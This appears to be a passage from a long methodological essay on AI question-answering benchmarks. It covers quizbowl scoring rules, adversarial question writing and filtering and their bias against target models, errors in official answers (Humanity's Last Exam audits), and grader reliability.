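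QANTA published more than one scoring scheme for 2026. The live matches use the usual ten points and five-point penalty. The online leaderboard replays each system against recorded human buzzes, and the system scores only if it buzzes before the human. QANTA's *Computer Rules*, which cover prizes for submitted systems, instead add points for early answers.

| What the system does | Live match | Online leaderboard | Computer rules |
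|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the first possible point | +10 | +1 if before the human | 15 |
| Right later in the first quarter | +10 | +1 if before the human | 13 |
| Right in the second quarter | +10 | +1 if before the human | 12 |
| Right in the third quarter | +10 | +1 if before the human | 11 |
| Right in the last quarter | +10 | +1 if before the human | 10 |
| Wrong on the first buzz | −5 | −0.5 if before the human | no penalty listed |
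| No buzz | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schemes favour different behaviour. On the leaderboard, as in a live match, a system that would otherwise never answer should buzz only if its chance of being right is above one third. At least two entries have negative tossup scores, so they would have done better by never buzzing. Under the computer rules, a system that would otherwise not answer loses no points by guessing wrong, but an early mistake still forfeits the ten points available at the end. A system that is sure to know the answer by the giveaway should therefore buzz in the first quarter only if its chance of being right is above 10/13, or about 77%.

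When two systems buzz at the same word, as often happens, the leaderboard gives precedence to the one that is cheaper to run. It measures cost in dollars for each portion of the question that the system reads, with up to about 20 portions per tossup. This discourages developers from making a large model reconsider its answer after every few words.

The computer rules make size a direct part of the score. A system of size S in a class with a limit of C keeps only a fraction of its raw points V:

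V′ = V × (1 − S/C)

In the 6 GB class, a 600 MB system keeps 90% of its points, a 3 GB system keeps half, and a system that fills the limit scores zero. The 3 GB system would need 1.8 times as many raw points as the 600 MB system to tie with it. This is a reasonable way to encourage small systems, which was one of the competition's aims, but the resulting ranking is a poor measure of which system knows most.

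The computer rules also invite systems to report a confidence between 0 and 1, which the organisers use for analysis but not for scoring. A system's calibration therefore affects its score only through its decisions to commit to an answer. But QANTA's *Computer Teams* page for entrants lists a calibration score among the criteria, so the organisers' descriptions don't quite agree.

### What else moves the score

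Expected wins and CalScore both depend on who the human players were. Suppose system A answers half of all questions at the 30% mark and never gets the rest, while system B answers 80% of them at the 80% mark. On the corrected QANTA curve, A earns 0.46 and B earns 0.44. Against weaker players, the credit might be 0.97 at the 30% mark and 0.70 at the 80% mark. A would then earn 0.49 and B 0.56, so B would rank first even though neither system had changed. GRACE's players averaged 5.5 years of experience, and Sung and colleagues warn that differences in human skill can greatly affect such comparisons. Scores based on different groups of players aren't comparable unless researchers publish the human buzz records so that others can recalculate the scores.

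The method of measuring confidence can matter even more. Sung and colleagues both asked the model to state a probability and averaged the probabilities it assigned to the tokens, or pieces of text, in its answer.

| Model | Brier, stated | Brier, token | CalScore, stated | CalScore, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.274 | 0.380 | 0.588 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.341 | 0.604 | 0.661 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.373 | 0.323 | 0.719 | 0.679 |
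| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.623 | 0.302 | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.490 | 0.774 | 0.803 | 0.921 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.716 | 0.553 | 0.881 | 0.846 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has the second-worst Brier score of the six models when it states its confidence, but the best when the score uses token probabilities. The same switch moves GPT-4 from first to third on CalScore, although the models' knowledge hasn't changed. A calibration figure therefore depends partly on the testers' choice of method, so a benchmark that reports only one per model should at least use the same method for every model and say which it used.

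The buzzing threshold is the hardest of these to separate from ability, because developers can tune it without teaching the model anything. Das and Provath tried three thresholds on a small set of practice tossups. With the threshold at 75% stated confidence, a quarter of the system's buzzes were right and its expected score was −0.2. At 85% the score rose to 0, and at 90% every buzz was right and the score was +0.5. The practice set was probably a handful of questions, so the exact numbers mean little, but Rodriguez and colleagues found the same effect at a much larger scale. Using the same guesser throughout, they measured expected wins of 0.013 with the fixed-threshold buzzer and 0.302 with their best trained buzzer. A perfect buzzer, which always buzzes as soon as the guesser settles on the right answer, would have reached 0.502.

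Whether tuning should count depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a system to answer customers' questions cares about the answers it commits to, so a better threshold is a real improvement. Someone who wants to know which model knows more should look at accuracy after each clue, or at expected wins with a perfect buzzer. Publishing the perfect-buzzer score next to the actual one would serve both readers. The guesser tested by Rodriguez and colleagues scored 0.502 with a perfect buzzer and 0.302 with the best trained one, a loss of 40% of the credit its answers could have earned.

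## Writing questions against live models

Scoring a buzz by its position assumes that an early correct answer comes from knowledge. Ordering the clues from hard to easy doesn't guarantee this, because the order reflects how many people know each fact, and a fact that hardly anyone knows may still appear in nearly the same words in a program's training data.

### What graded clues miss

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for pattern matching in their 2019 programs by comparing BERT with the keyword search, which only matches words. By the end of the tossups, the search had also answered most of the questions BERT got right, and the two mostly failed on the same questions. They took this as a hint that BERT was matching patterns too. The hint is weak because two programs that learned from the same old tossups would tend to get the easiest questions right and the hardest ones wrong however they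 worked.

Single questions, such as the one on the Mughal emperors that echoed a training question, are better evidence. A neural model answered a question on turbulence from the first sentence, which the keyword search couldn't do, but its answer depended on one word. The sentence called turbulence a "phenomenon", a word that occurred 23 times in the 27 training questions with the same answer. When Rodriguez and colleagues deleted the word, the model answered "Ising model", a model of magnetism. It was also wrong when they replaced the word with "event" or "occurrence", though none of these changes would confuse someone who knew the physics.

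A question writer is unlikely to guess that the word "phenomenon" gives the answer away to a model. Adversarial writing addresses this by showing writers a model's answers as they type.

### The writing loop

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues built a tool of this kind for quizbowl players, described in *Trick Me If You Can* (2018). The writer chooses an answer and starts writing a question. The screen lists the model's five best guesses, marks the earliest point in the question where the right answer ranks first, and highlights the words that contributed most to the current guess. For a neural model, the tool chooses these words by estimating how much the guess's probability would fall without each one. For a search system, it highlights the words that match stored text. The writer then rewrites the clue until the model answers incorrectly, or at least needs more of the question to answer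 correctly.

In the paper's worked example, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer pieces that became the basis of his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*, and the model immediately answers correctly. Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, so the question writer instead describes him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein and adds that the theme may be by Ignaz Pleyel. The model now answers Chopin. The next clue names the variations, and the model answers correctly again until the writer translates the title into German.

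Describing Pohl by his job makes a better clue because a player has to know who he was. Translating the title is closer to a trick. It makes little difference to someone who knows the piece, and it probably worked only because the program had rarely seen the German title.

The question writers whom Wallace and colleagues interviewed said the tool was most useful for exposing stock clues. One had written a clue for the Congress of Vienna about Kraków becoming a free city, without realising how often earlier writers had used it. The tool didn't require questions to stump the model, so some writers gave up and submitted ones it could answer.

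*A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing* (Liu, 2024) describes a later tool that also lists the most similar past questions. Liu adds a reasoning step to a clue that says Aaron Copland wrote the opera *The Tender Land*. The new clue describes the work as a 1954 opera inspired by James Agee's book on Southern sharecroppers, so a player must identify the book and then the opera before reaching Copland. Liu tried the tool on only ten questions, and the program answered all ten correctly by the end.

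The screen can't tell an author whether people will still find the question fair. The last step is therefore to try it on players.

### How people and models did

For Wallace and colleagues, 115 authors wrote 1,213 adversarial questions, 807 against a search system and 406 against a neural network. The researchers read 60 of these to intermediate and expert players, mixed with 60 from a national high school championship. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, with 41.6% of the question still unread compared with 28.3% on the standard ones, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0047). The adversarial questions were apparently no harder for these players and may have been easier. The check covered only 5% of the set, although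 the other questions had gone through the same submission process.

The models did much worse on these questions. One neural network, whose guesses the question writers had not seen, got 54.1% of ordinary questions right when it read them to the end, but only 32.4% of those from the first round of writing against the search system. Most of the drop came in the middle of the question. The models got only about 10% right on the opening clues of either kind of question, and they recovered towards the giveaway.

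Questions written against the search system also fooled the neural networks, but questions written against a neural network hardly affected the search. Wallace and colleagues suggest that writers targeting the search removed telling names that both kinds of program used, while the neural network was also sensitive to changes in phrasing that did not affect the search. One writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of communist leaders from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao, to a tossup on Tiananmen Square. The network then failed on a clue about the *World Economic Herald* that it had recognised before.

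The best quizbowl program of the time, made by the company Studio Ousia, also did worse on tossups written against the search system. In 2017 it had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions. On 40 such tossups, it lost 300–30 to a team of comparable strength.

Wallace and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 questions to see what made them difficult for the models, and placed some in more than one category.

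| Source of difficulty | Share | Description or example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | A clue from old questions, reworded to remove matching phrases |
| New clue | 26% | A critic praises *The Little Foxes* for getting the price of eggs right |
| Several steps | 25% | The "I Have a Dream" speech took place at a monument to this man (Abraham Lincoln) |
| Combining known clues | 15% | This man died at the Battle of the Thames, and his brother was Tenskwatawa (Tecumseh) |
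| Wrong type of answer suggested | 7% | This man appeared in the film *Contact* (Bill Clinton; the model answered Don Cheadle) |
| Logic or arithmetic | 5% | This number is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae (450) |

Success on paraphrases and new clues, the two largest groups, depends heavily on how much text a model has seen, so these questions are probably the least likely to stump a model trained on much of the web. Questions with several steps come closer to testing whether a model uses the facts, at least until the chain of steps becomes familiar.

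### AdvQA and the arrival of language models

By spring 2023, writers faced much stronger models, and it was also harder to see why a model gave a particular answer. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) describes a writing competition held in 2023. The questions became the AdvQA dataset, which *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) presents in full.

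AdvQA questions are usually a sentence or two long, so they lack a tossup's graded clues. The writer starts from the Wikipedia page of the intended answer. As they write, the screen shows the passages that two search systems retrieve and the answers that two language models, DistilBERT and T5, give. If the intended answer ranks first among the retrieved passages, the question hasn't fooled the search and the writer should rephrase it. ChatGPT was too slow to give live feedback, so it answered the questions only afterwards, whereas GRACE's writers worked against GPT-3.5.

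The writers produced 399 drafts. An expert editor corrected some and rejected others, and eight teams of three or four trivia players then answered the questions in matches against models. The players could flag any question that seemed ambiguous or badly worded. The final set had 182 questions, 46% of the drafts. Among questions from trivia writers, 57% were acceptable, compared with 38% of those from college students. To discourage bad questions, the organisers offered prizes of up to $500 based on AdvScore, a measure that favours questions that people answer better than models do.

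The most common temptation was to write vague questions. Writers who couldn't fool the models fairly sometimes wrote questions that nobody could answer with confidence, such as one about songs from 1987 with a line that rhymes with "ketchup". Editing didn't remove the problem. According to the competition paper, no human team correctly answered 81 of the 184 edited questions. Some of these may have been sound but very hard. Even so, players did much better on the earlier quizbowl questions, where they scored 89.7%.

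Sung and colleagues also argue that questions aimed at search systems carry over to language models, because 65% of the questions defeated both ChatGPT and DPR, one of the two search systems. That figure doesn't support the argument, since DPR failed on 97% of the questions and ChatGPT on 66%, and about 64% would have defeated both even if their failures were unrelated. ChatGPT's failure rate does suggest that the questions were hard for it, but not always for interesting reasons. One question mainly tested how recent its training data were. When asked which actor had defended his wife with a famous slap at an awards show, ChatGPT answered Brad Pitt, but it correctly answered Will Smith when given passages from Wikipedia.

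Writers' tactics changed too. In AdvQA, 57 of the 182 questions combined familiar clues and 50 needed several steps, while only 24 relied mainly on new clues. Paraphrase, the largest group in the earlier quizbowl set, isn't on Sung and colleagues' list of tactics. One of their questions asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS. GPT-4 answered with the country, Russia, instead of its president, Vladimir Putin.

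### Filtering questions

Adversarial filtering is simpler than adversarial writing. Authors submit finished questions, models attempt them, and the organisers discard the ones the models solve. Nobody has to work out why a model succeeded, but filtering does not improve the questions that remain.

Humanity's Last Exam used a filter of this kind. A model used in such a filter would score zero on the finished test if it always gave the same answers, so any points it earns come from answers that vary between attempts. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with a model not used in the filter.

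*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) used a looser rule for its 100 research-level mathematics questions, written by 49 mathematicians. Five models from different companies each attempted a question once, without web search or code execution, and the question could go forward if at most three solved it. This rule can keep questions that only the strongest model solves, which are useful for ranking. On the final set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions in this first attempt, while the other four solved between 6 and 15. Many contributors also revised their questions after reading the models' replies, even when the questions had already passed, so the collection combines filtering with adversarial writing.

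A single attempt is an unreliable filter. When three of the models later tried every question 20 times, all three had higher average success rates than on the first attempt.

| Model | Solved in the first attempt | Average over 20 attempts | Solved at least once in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 52% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 15% | 44% |

Some increase is expected, because the filter keeps questions that a model got wrong by chance, and the model will get some of them right on another attempt. An outside company ran the repeated attempts, so differences in settings may also have contributed. Either way, models may still be able to answer questions they failed during filtering.

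### The bias against the target model

The main objection to both methods is that choosing questions because one model fails them puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose that models A, B and C each solve 60 of 100 drafts. C, a close relative of A, solves 55 of the drafts that A solves, and B solves 45 of them. If the organisers keep only the 40 drafts that A fails, A scores 0, C scores 5 and B scores 15, although all three models did equally well on the full set.

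The Leipzig results allow a rough check with recent models. In September 2026, Stump and colleagues ran newer models on all 100 questions, this time with web search and code, and counted how many questions each pair of models both solved. These counts let us work out what would have happened if one of the models had been used as a strict filter.

| Model | Solved, all 100 questions | Solved, of the 9 that GPT-6 Astra failed | Solved, of the 15 that Claude Opus 5.5 failed |
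|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75 | 3 | 2 |

Each count in the last two columns is the number of questions that the model solved and the filtering model did not. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 questions, and GPT-6 Astra also solved 81 of them, which leaves 4.

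On the full set, GPT-6 Sol beats Claude Fable 5.1 by seven questions. It would win 10 to 2 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the filter but lose 5 to 0 with GPT-6 Astra. The choice of filter would therefore determine which company's model came out ahead. However, the filtered sets are very small, at nine and fifteen questions. The GPT-6 Astra filter also lowers the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, much less than that of GPT-6 Sol.

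Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection on a larger scale, with 18 language models that were tiny by current standards. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions, then removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right. In one of the four datasets they filtered, a system must decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing gets about a third right. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model.

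The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to another. No model rose when it served as its own filter, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, typically dropped several places. Phang and colleagues point out that a few lucky answers can reshuffle the ranking when scores are packed between 35% and 45%, but luck would push a middling model up about as often as down.

Filtering also tended to keep disputed questions. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less about the remaining questions when the filtering model was stronger. Such questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which. This supports the worry that adversarial tests reward oddities, because comparisons between models come to depend on the questions with the least certain answers.

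The evidence on adversarial writing is thinner. Crowdworkers wrote Adversarial NLI, a dataset for the same sentence-comparison task, in three rounds, first against BERT and then against versions of a stronger model, RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at about chance on the last two rounds, while the largest models did better. RoBERTa scored clearly below chance, so its score must partly reflect how the writers chose the questions. However, Phang and colleagues tested only two of the target models, too few for a firm conclusion.

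### Ways to reduce the bias

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presents a platform for adversarial writing in repeated rounds and answers several of these objections. To keep a dataset from depending too heavily on one target, it recommends using several models with different designs. The fourth round of Adversarial NLI, for example, used two. This spreads the disadvantage among the targets but still favors models outside the group. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for models that don't exist yet. For a fair ranking, either all the competing models or none of them should serve as targets.

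Another safeguard is to have other people check each question that fools a model. How strictly they check matters, because at least three out of five people had approved every disputed question in Phang and colleagues' study. Wallace and colleagues used a stricter test, having skilled players answer the questions in a match. But even strict checking doesn't remove the bias against the target model, because a sound question can still be one that the target happens to fail.

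Kiela and colleagues also recommend mixing adversarial questions with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources, to measure both typical and worst-case performance. They cite an experiment in which training a question-answering model only on adversarial examples made it worse at ordinary questions, while training on both kinds avoided this. That result concerns training, but it suggests that neither kind of question can replace the other. They also advise testing new models on every earlier round as well as the latest, in case writers have concentrated on one weakness and models have become worse elsewhere.

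Kiela and colleagues put the price of writing and checking an Adversarial NLI example at about $1, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets of the same type. The price is likely to rise as models improve, because more attempts will fail. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a confirmed model error.

As an easier precaution, Phang and colleagues recommend against judging how hard an adversarial test is by the scores of the models used to create it. Testers can also report those models' scores separately from the main ranking.

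## Checking the questions that decide a ranking

A model can fail an adversarial question because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Adversarial filtering makes wrong official answers more common. Suppose that 5 of 100 draft questions have wrong official answers, and that the filtering models solve 76 of the other 95. The models will rarely match the five wrong answers, so the organisers keep all five along with 19 sound questions. The share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%.

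Thorough checking takes a lot of expert time, so it helps to know which questions affect the ranking most.

### How many questions a ranking needs

A question can't help rank two systems if both are sure to get it right, if both are sure to get it wrong, or if its official answer is wrong. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger call the share of remaining questions the effective dataset proportion, ρ. If a test of 2,500 questions has 1,000 that are too easy, 500 that are impossible and 375 with wrong official answers, 625 are left and ρ is 0.25.

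A short calculation gives the approximate size of test needed. Let p be the two systems' average accuracy on the effective questions, and let Δ be the gap between them. Over n such questions, the better system leads by nΔ on average. If the two systems' answers are independent, luck moves this lead up or down with a standard deviation of √(2np(1 − p)). The better system finishes ahead 95% of the time when its average lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

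nΔ = 1.645 √(2np(1 − p))

Solving for n, then dividing by ρ because only that share of the test is effective, gives the total number of questions:

N = 2(1.645²) p(1 − p) / (ρΔ²)

The table shows N for systems that get about 80% of the effective questions right.

| Gap between the systems | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 346 | 693 | 1,385 |
| 2 points | 2,165 | 4,330 | 8,660 |
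| 1 point | 8,660 | 17,320 | 34,640 |

Halving the gap quadruples the required number of questions, while halving ρ doubles it. Because p and Δ describe only the effective questions, leaderboard scores for the whole test can't be used in the formula directly. If ρ is 0.25, a two-point lead on the whole test is an eight-point lead on the effective questions.

Even a test large enough to put the better system ahead 95% of the time would show a statistically significant lead (one-sided, at the 5% level) only about half the time.

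Boyd-Graber and Börschinger found the numbers by simulation, drawing random scores for two systems 5,000 times. They report that a test needs 2,500 questions if all are effective and 15,000 if only a quarter are. The first figure matches the formula for a gap of just under two points at 80% accuracy. The second looks too high. Their simulation uses ρ only to scale down the number of questions, so a ρ of 0.25 should multiply the test size by four, to 10,000.

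The formula usually overstates how many questions are needed, because real systems tend to find the same questions hard. On the Leipzig mathematics questions, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85. If their answers were independent, there would be about 21 questions that exactly one of them solved. There were 14, of which GPT-6 Astra solved ten and Claude Opus 5.5 solved four. If these rates are typical, comparing the two models question by question would put GPT-6 Astra ahead 95% of the time with about 103 questions, compared with 157 if their answers were independent.

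### Why errors in the middle do most damage

Suppose two systems take a test of 100 questions. Both solve 40 of them, and neither can solve another 20. On the remaining 40, the better system is right 60% of the time and the weaker one 50%, so their expected scores are 64 and 60. If 16 of the questions that both systems solve have wrong official answers, each system loses 16 points and the lead is still four. If the 16 wrong answers are instead among the 40 questions that separate the systems, the expected lead falls to 2.4.

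The lead can fall further if the wrong official answer is a common mistake. If the weaker system makes that mistake 30% of the time and the better one 20%, the 16 faulty questions favour the weaker system and the lead shrinks to 0.8.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger expected errors to be concentrated in this middle group, because in 2020 people and computers sometimes struggled with the same questions. People who write or check questions are more likely to make mistakes when the subject is difficult.

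This is why tournament editors work hardest on what they call the bubble, the questions most likely to separate the top teams. An AI tester can find the bubble by running several models and picking out the questions where they disagree, or where one model's answers vary between attempts. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger think easy questions should stay in the test too, since otherwise researchers could end up with systems that can't answer simple questions, such as who is buried in Grant's tomb.

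They also put quizbowl's own ρ at nearly 1, reasoning that a tossup separates players at every clue. They didn't measure it, and a tossup with a difficulty cliff wouldn't separate players at every clue.

### From the author to the expert ruling

After the author assembles the clues, a subject editor removes ambiguities, adjusts the list of acceptable answers and reworks clues that don't separate players well. A set editor (a "packetizer" in quizbowl) then reviews the questions together to keep the difficulty even, cover a range of topics and remove repeats.

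Editors often prevent ambiguity by ruling out the wrong answer in the question itself. In a tossup on the television doctor Gregory House, players hear that the answer isn't Sherlock Holmes before they hear the clue about living at 221B. By contrast, Natural Questions, a benchmark built from Google searches, includes a question about when the US hockey team won the Olympics, and the only accepted answers are 1960 and 1980. Those are the men's ice hockey wins, but the question doesn't specify men's or ice hockey, and the US women's ice hockey team won in 1998 and 2018.

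A playtest should catch this kind of fault. The test's creators answer the questions themselves, preferably while keeping score, because a player who loses points to a hidden assumption will complain about it. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger recommend that all of a benchmark's co-authors compete. Paying crowdworkers to produce a human score doesn't serve the same purpose, since they have less reason to argue.

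The answer line sets out in advance how the moderator should treat different responses. For a tossup on potential energy, the moderator accepts specific kinds, such as gravitational potential energy. If a player says "energy", the moderator prompts them, which means asking for a more precise answer. The moderator rejects "potential" without a prompt, because in physics potential is a different quantity, usually energy per unit of mass or charge.

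Even this example has two flawed clues. The first clue is that the quantity satisfies Poisson's equation in Newtonian gravity. Textbooks normally state that equation for the gravitational potential, so a player who buzzed there with "potential" would have good grounds to protest. A later clue, printed in Boyd-Graber's 2019 version of the paper, gives one form of the energy as half the charge times the capacitance squared. The correct expression for a capacitor is half the capacitance times the voltage squared.

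Tournaments have a procedure for protests because no answer line can list every acceptable answer. Junior staff can accept a small variation, such as "America" for "USA", or throw out a question. Harder cases go to the tournament director. A director who lacks the expertise to decide writes a summary of the dispute that both sides approve, and sends it to an expert they both trust. The expert isn't told which player or team gave which answer.

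*Jeopardy!* uses a similar process. One clue asked for a fibre-optic instrument a surgeon could use to look inside you, and the expected answer was "laparoscope". A contestant answered "endoscope", and the host's staff ruled it wrong. During the commercial break, an advocate from an outside auditing company argued the contestant's case and wrote a summary without names. A separate panel of judges decided that "endoscope", the more general term, was also correct.

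Boyd-Graber and Börschinger want AI benchmarks to work the same way. All developers would submit their systems by one date, the organisers would reveal the questions and answers, and developers could protest before anyone calculated the scores. Most leaderboards instead accept entries at any time and have no process for such protests.

Under QANTA's 2026 rules, moderators always prompt people whose answers are too general or too specific. The tournament director announces on the day whether moderators will also prompt models, and the decision applies to every model. Without prompts, a model that answers "energy" loses points where a person would get a second chance.

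### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how Humanity's Last Exam went through two rounds of expert review and a public review period. In April 2025, Scale AI removed errors that outsiders had reported for rewards. It also checked by hand the questions that models might answer with a web search, and used reserve questions to replace some of those it removed.

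This process still left many errors. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the chemistry and biology questions without images. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, and that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

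Phan and colleagues responded by adding their own check to a revised version of their paper. On a subset of questions related to health, biology and chemistry, they estimated the rate of expert disagreement at 18%, or 25% under a different rule for counting disagreement. The 18% and 29% figures differ partly because the two groups counted different things. An expert may accept an answer that a published study contradicts, and studies at the frontier of a subject often contradict each other.

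*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit that covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its official answer and its explanation. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to find questions where the models strongly disagreed with the official answer. In-house experts then made the final decision and passed 668 questions without changes.

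For questions that looked fixable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and in-house experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because settling them would require rare expertise or an assumption that the question doesn't state.

The 73% includes many questions whose corrections affected only the explanation, which isn't scored, and others marked "uncertain", which doesn't mean incorrect. It therefore shouldn't be read as the share of the exam that was faulty. Zhai and colleagues' scores allow a better estimate. They ran eight models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, averaging five attempts at each. Their results table covers seven of the models and also gives scores for the questions whose wording or answer they had edited.

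| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
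| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Apart from luck, the change in the overall score can come only from the edited questions. For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the edited questions, so the auditors must have edited the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. That share is close to FutureHouse's figure, though the auditors' edits include repairs to garbled notation as well as corrections to wrong answers.

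The errors lowered every model's score by 8 to 12 points but hardly affected the overall order. Correcting them broke the tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max and left the rest of the order unchanged, though Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the edited questions, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first, but that may be luck. It leads by only 2.3 points, and by the formula above, a set of about 560 questions needs a gap of about five.

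Correcting the questions changed the models' apparent calibration even more, because a model that is confident and right looks badly overconfident when the official answer is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the edited questions.

Some of the corrections are open to dispute. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept a piece if both models were identical. The official answer was that it would not always accept, because graphics chips produce slightly different numbers when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had seen the effect in practice might prefer the original answer, so the safest correction would have been to state in the question whether it meant theory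 or practice.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since made HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. Artificial Analysis describes the method only in general terms, as cleaning and refining the original questions with help from research communities, and gives no error rate. A smaller set can rank models as reliably as a larger one. By the formula, 1,000 questions that are all effective do as well as 2,500 with a ρ of 0.4.

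### When the grader rejects a correct answer

A system can lose credit unfairly even when the question is sound and its official answer is correct. Many older benchmarks compared a system's words with the official answer. If that answer was "Mark Twain", most of them would reject "Samuel Clemens", Twain's real name.

Partial credit for matching words doesn't solve the problem. One question in the reading benchmark SQuAD asks what kind of vote the European Parliament needs to block a proposal. The answer "a majority of all MEPs" scores only 0.4 out of 1 because the official answer is "majority". Another asks what makes a computational problem inherently difficult. The official answer is that solving it requires significant resources, and the incomplete answer "significant resources" scores 0.57.

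Such cases can account for much of a lead. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger compared XLNet, which scored 94 on SQuAD, with a later version, XLNet-123, which scored 98. They examined 100 questions on which the later version had done better. In 56 cases the two answers were essentially the same, in 7 the official answer list omitted a correct alternative, and in 5 the question was bad, so only about a third of the wins were real.

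Programming benchmarks run tests on the code a model writes, and these tests serve as the answer line. A test may require a detail missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message, and so fail code that works. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, had similar faults even though people had screened its tasks. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

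For written answers, testers now often use a language model as the grader. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compare each response with the official answer. A model can recognise that Clemens is Twain, but it also makes mistakes of its own. If a grader rejects a share e of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, a system with true accuracy p receives an average score of

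p(1 − e) + (1 − p)f

The gap between two systems is therefore multiplied by 1 − e − f. If both error rates are 5%, a two-point gap becomes 1.8 points, and the number of questions needed at 80% accuracy rises from 2,165 to about 2,960.

Grader bias towards one system is worse, because adding questions doesn't correct it. If the grader rejects 3% more of one system's correct answers than of its rival's, and the first system is 80% accurate, that system loses 2.4 points. This is enough to reverse a two-point lead, however many questions the test has.

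Artificial Analysis takes some precautions against this. In one test based on long documents, the grader doesn't know which model wrote the answer. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the company uses graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards any one family of models. Only one of these graders makes each decision, so individual mistakes go uncorrected. A majority vote of three graders would correct some of them. If each grader were right 95% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 99.3% of the time. Models with similar training probably share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

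Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in its August update that better grading had raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely the same. This suggests that the earlier graders had mostly been too strict, and about equally strict with every model. It doesn't show how often the current graders are wrong. To find out, testers would need people to regrade a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them.

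### The cost of checking, and how it can tilt a ranking

Reviewing 2,500 questions for five minutes each takes about 210 hours. Having two experts each spend an hour on every question would take 5,000 hours, twice the time needed to write the questions at an hour each. Limiting this full check to a bubble of 625 questions would reduce the total to 1,250 hours. Zhai and colleagues' process was even more demanding, because a repaired question went through an outside review, an in-house decision, two repair teams and a final ruling.

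The choice of questions to check can also bias the result. Suppose system A solves 60 of 100 questions and system B solves 58. B's developers protest five questions that B failed, and the organisers agree that all five are ambiguous and delete them. If A had solved four of the five, its score drops to 56 while B's stays at 58. B overtakes A, even though every ruling was fair, because only B's developers looked for faults.

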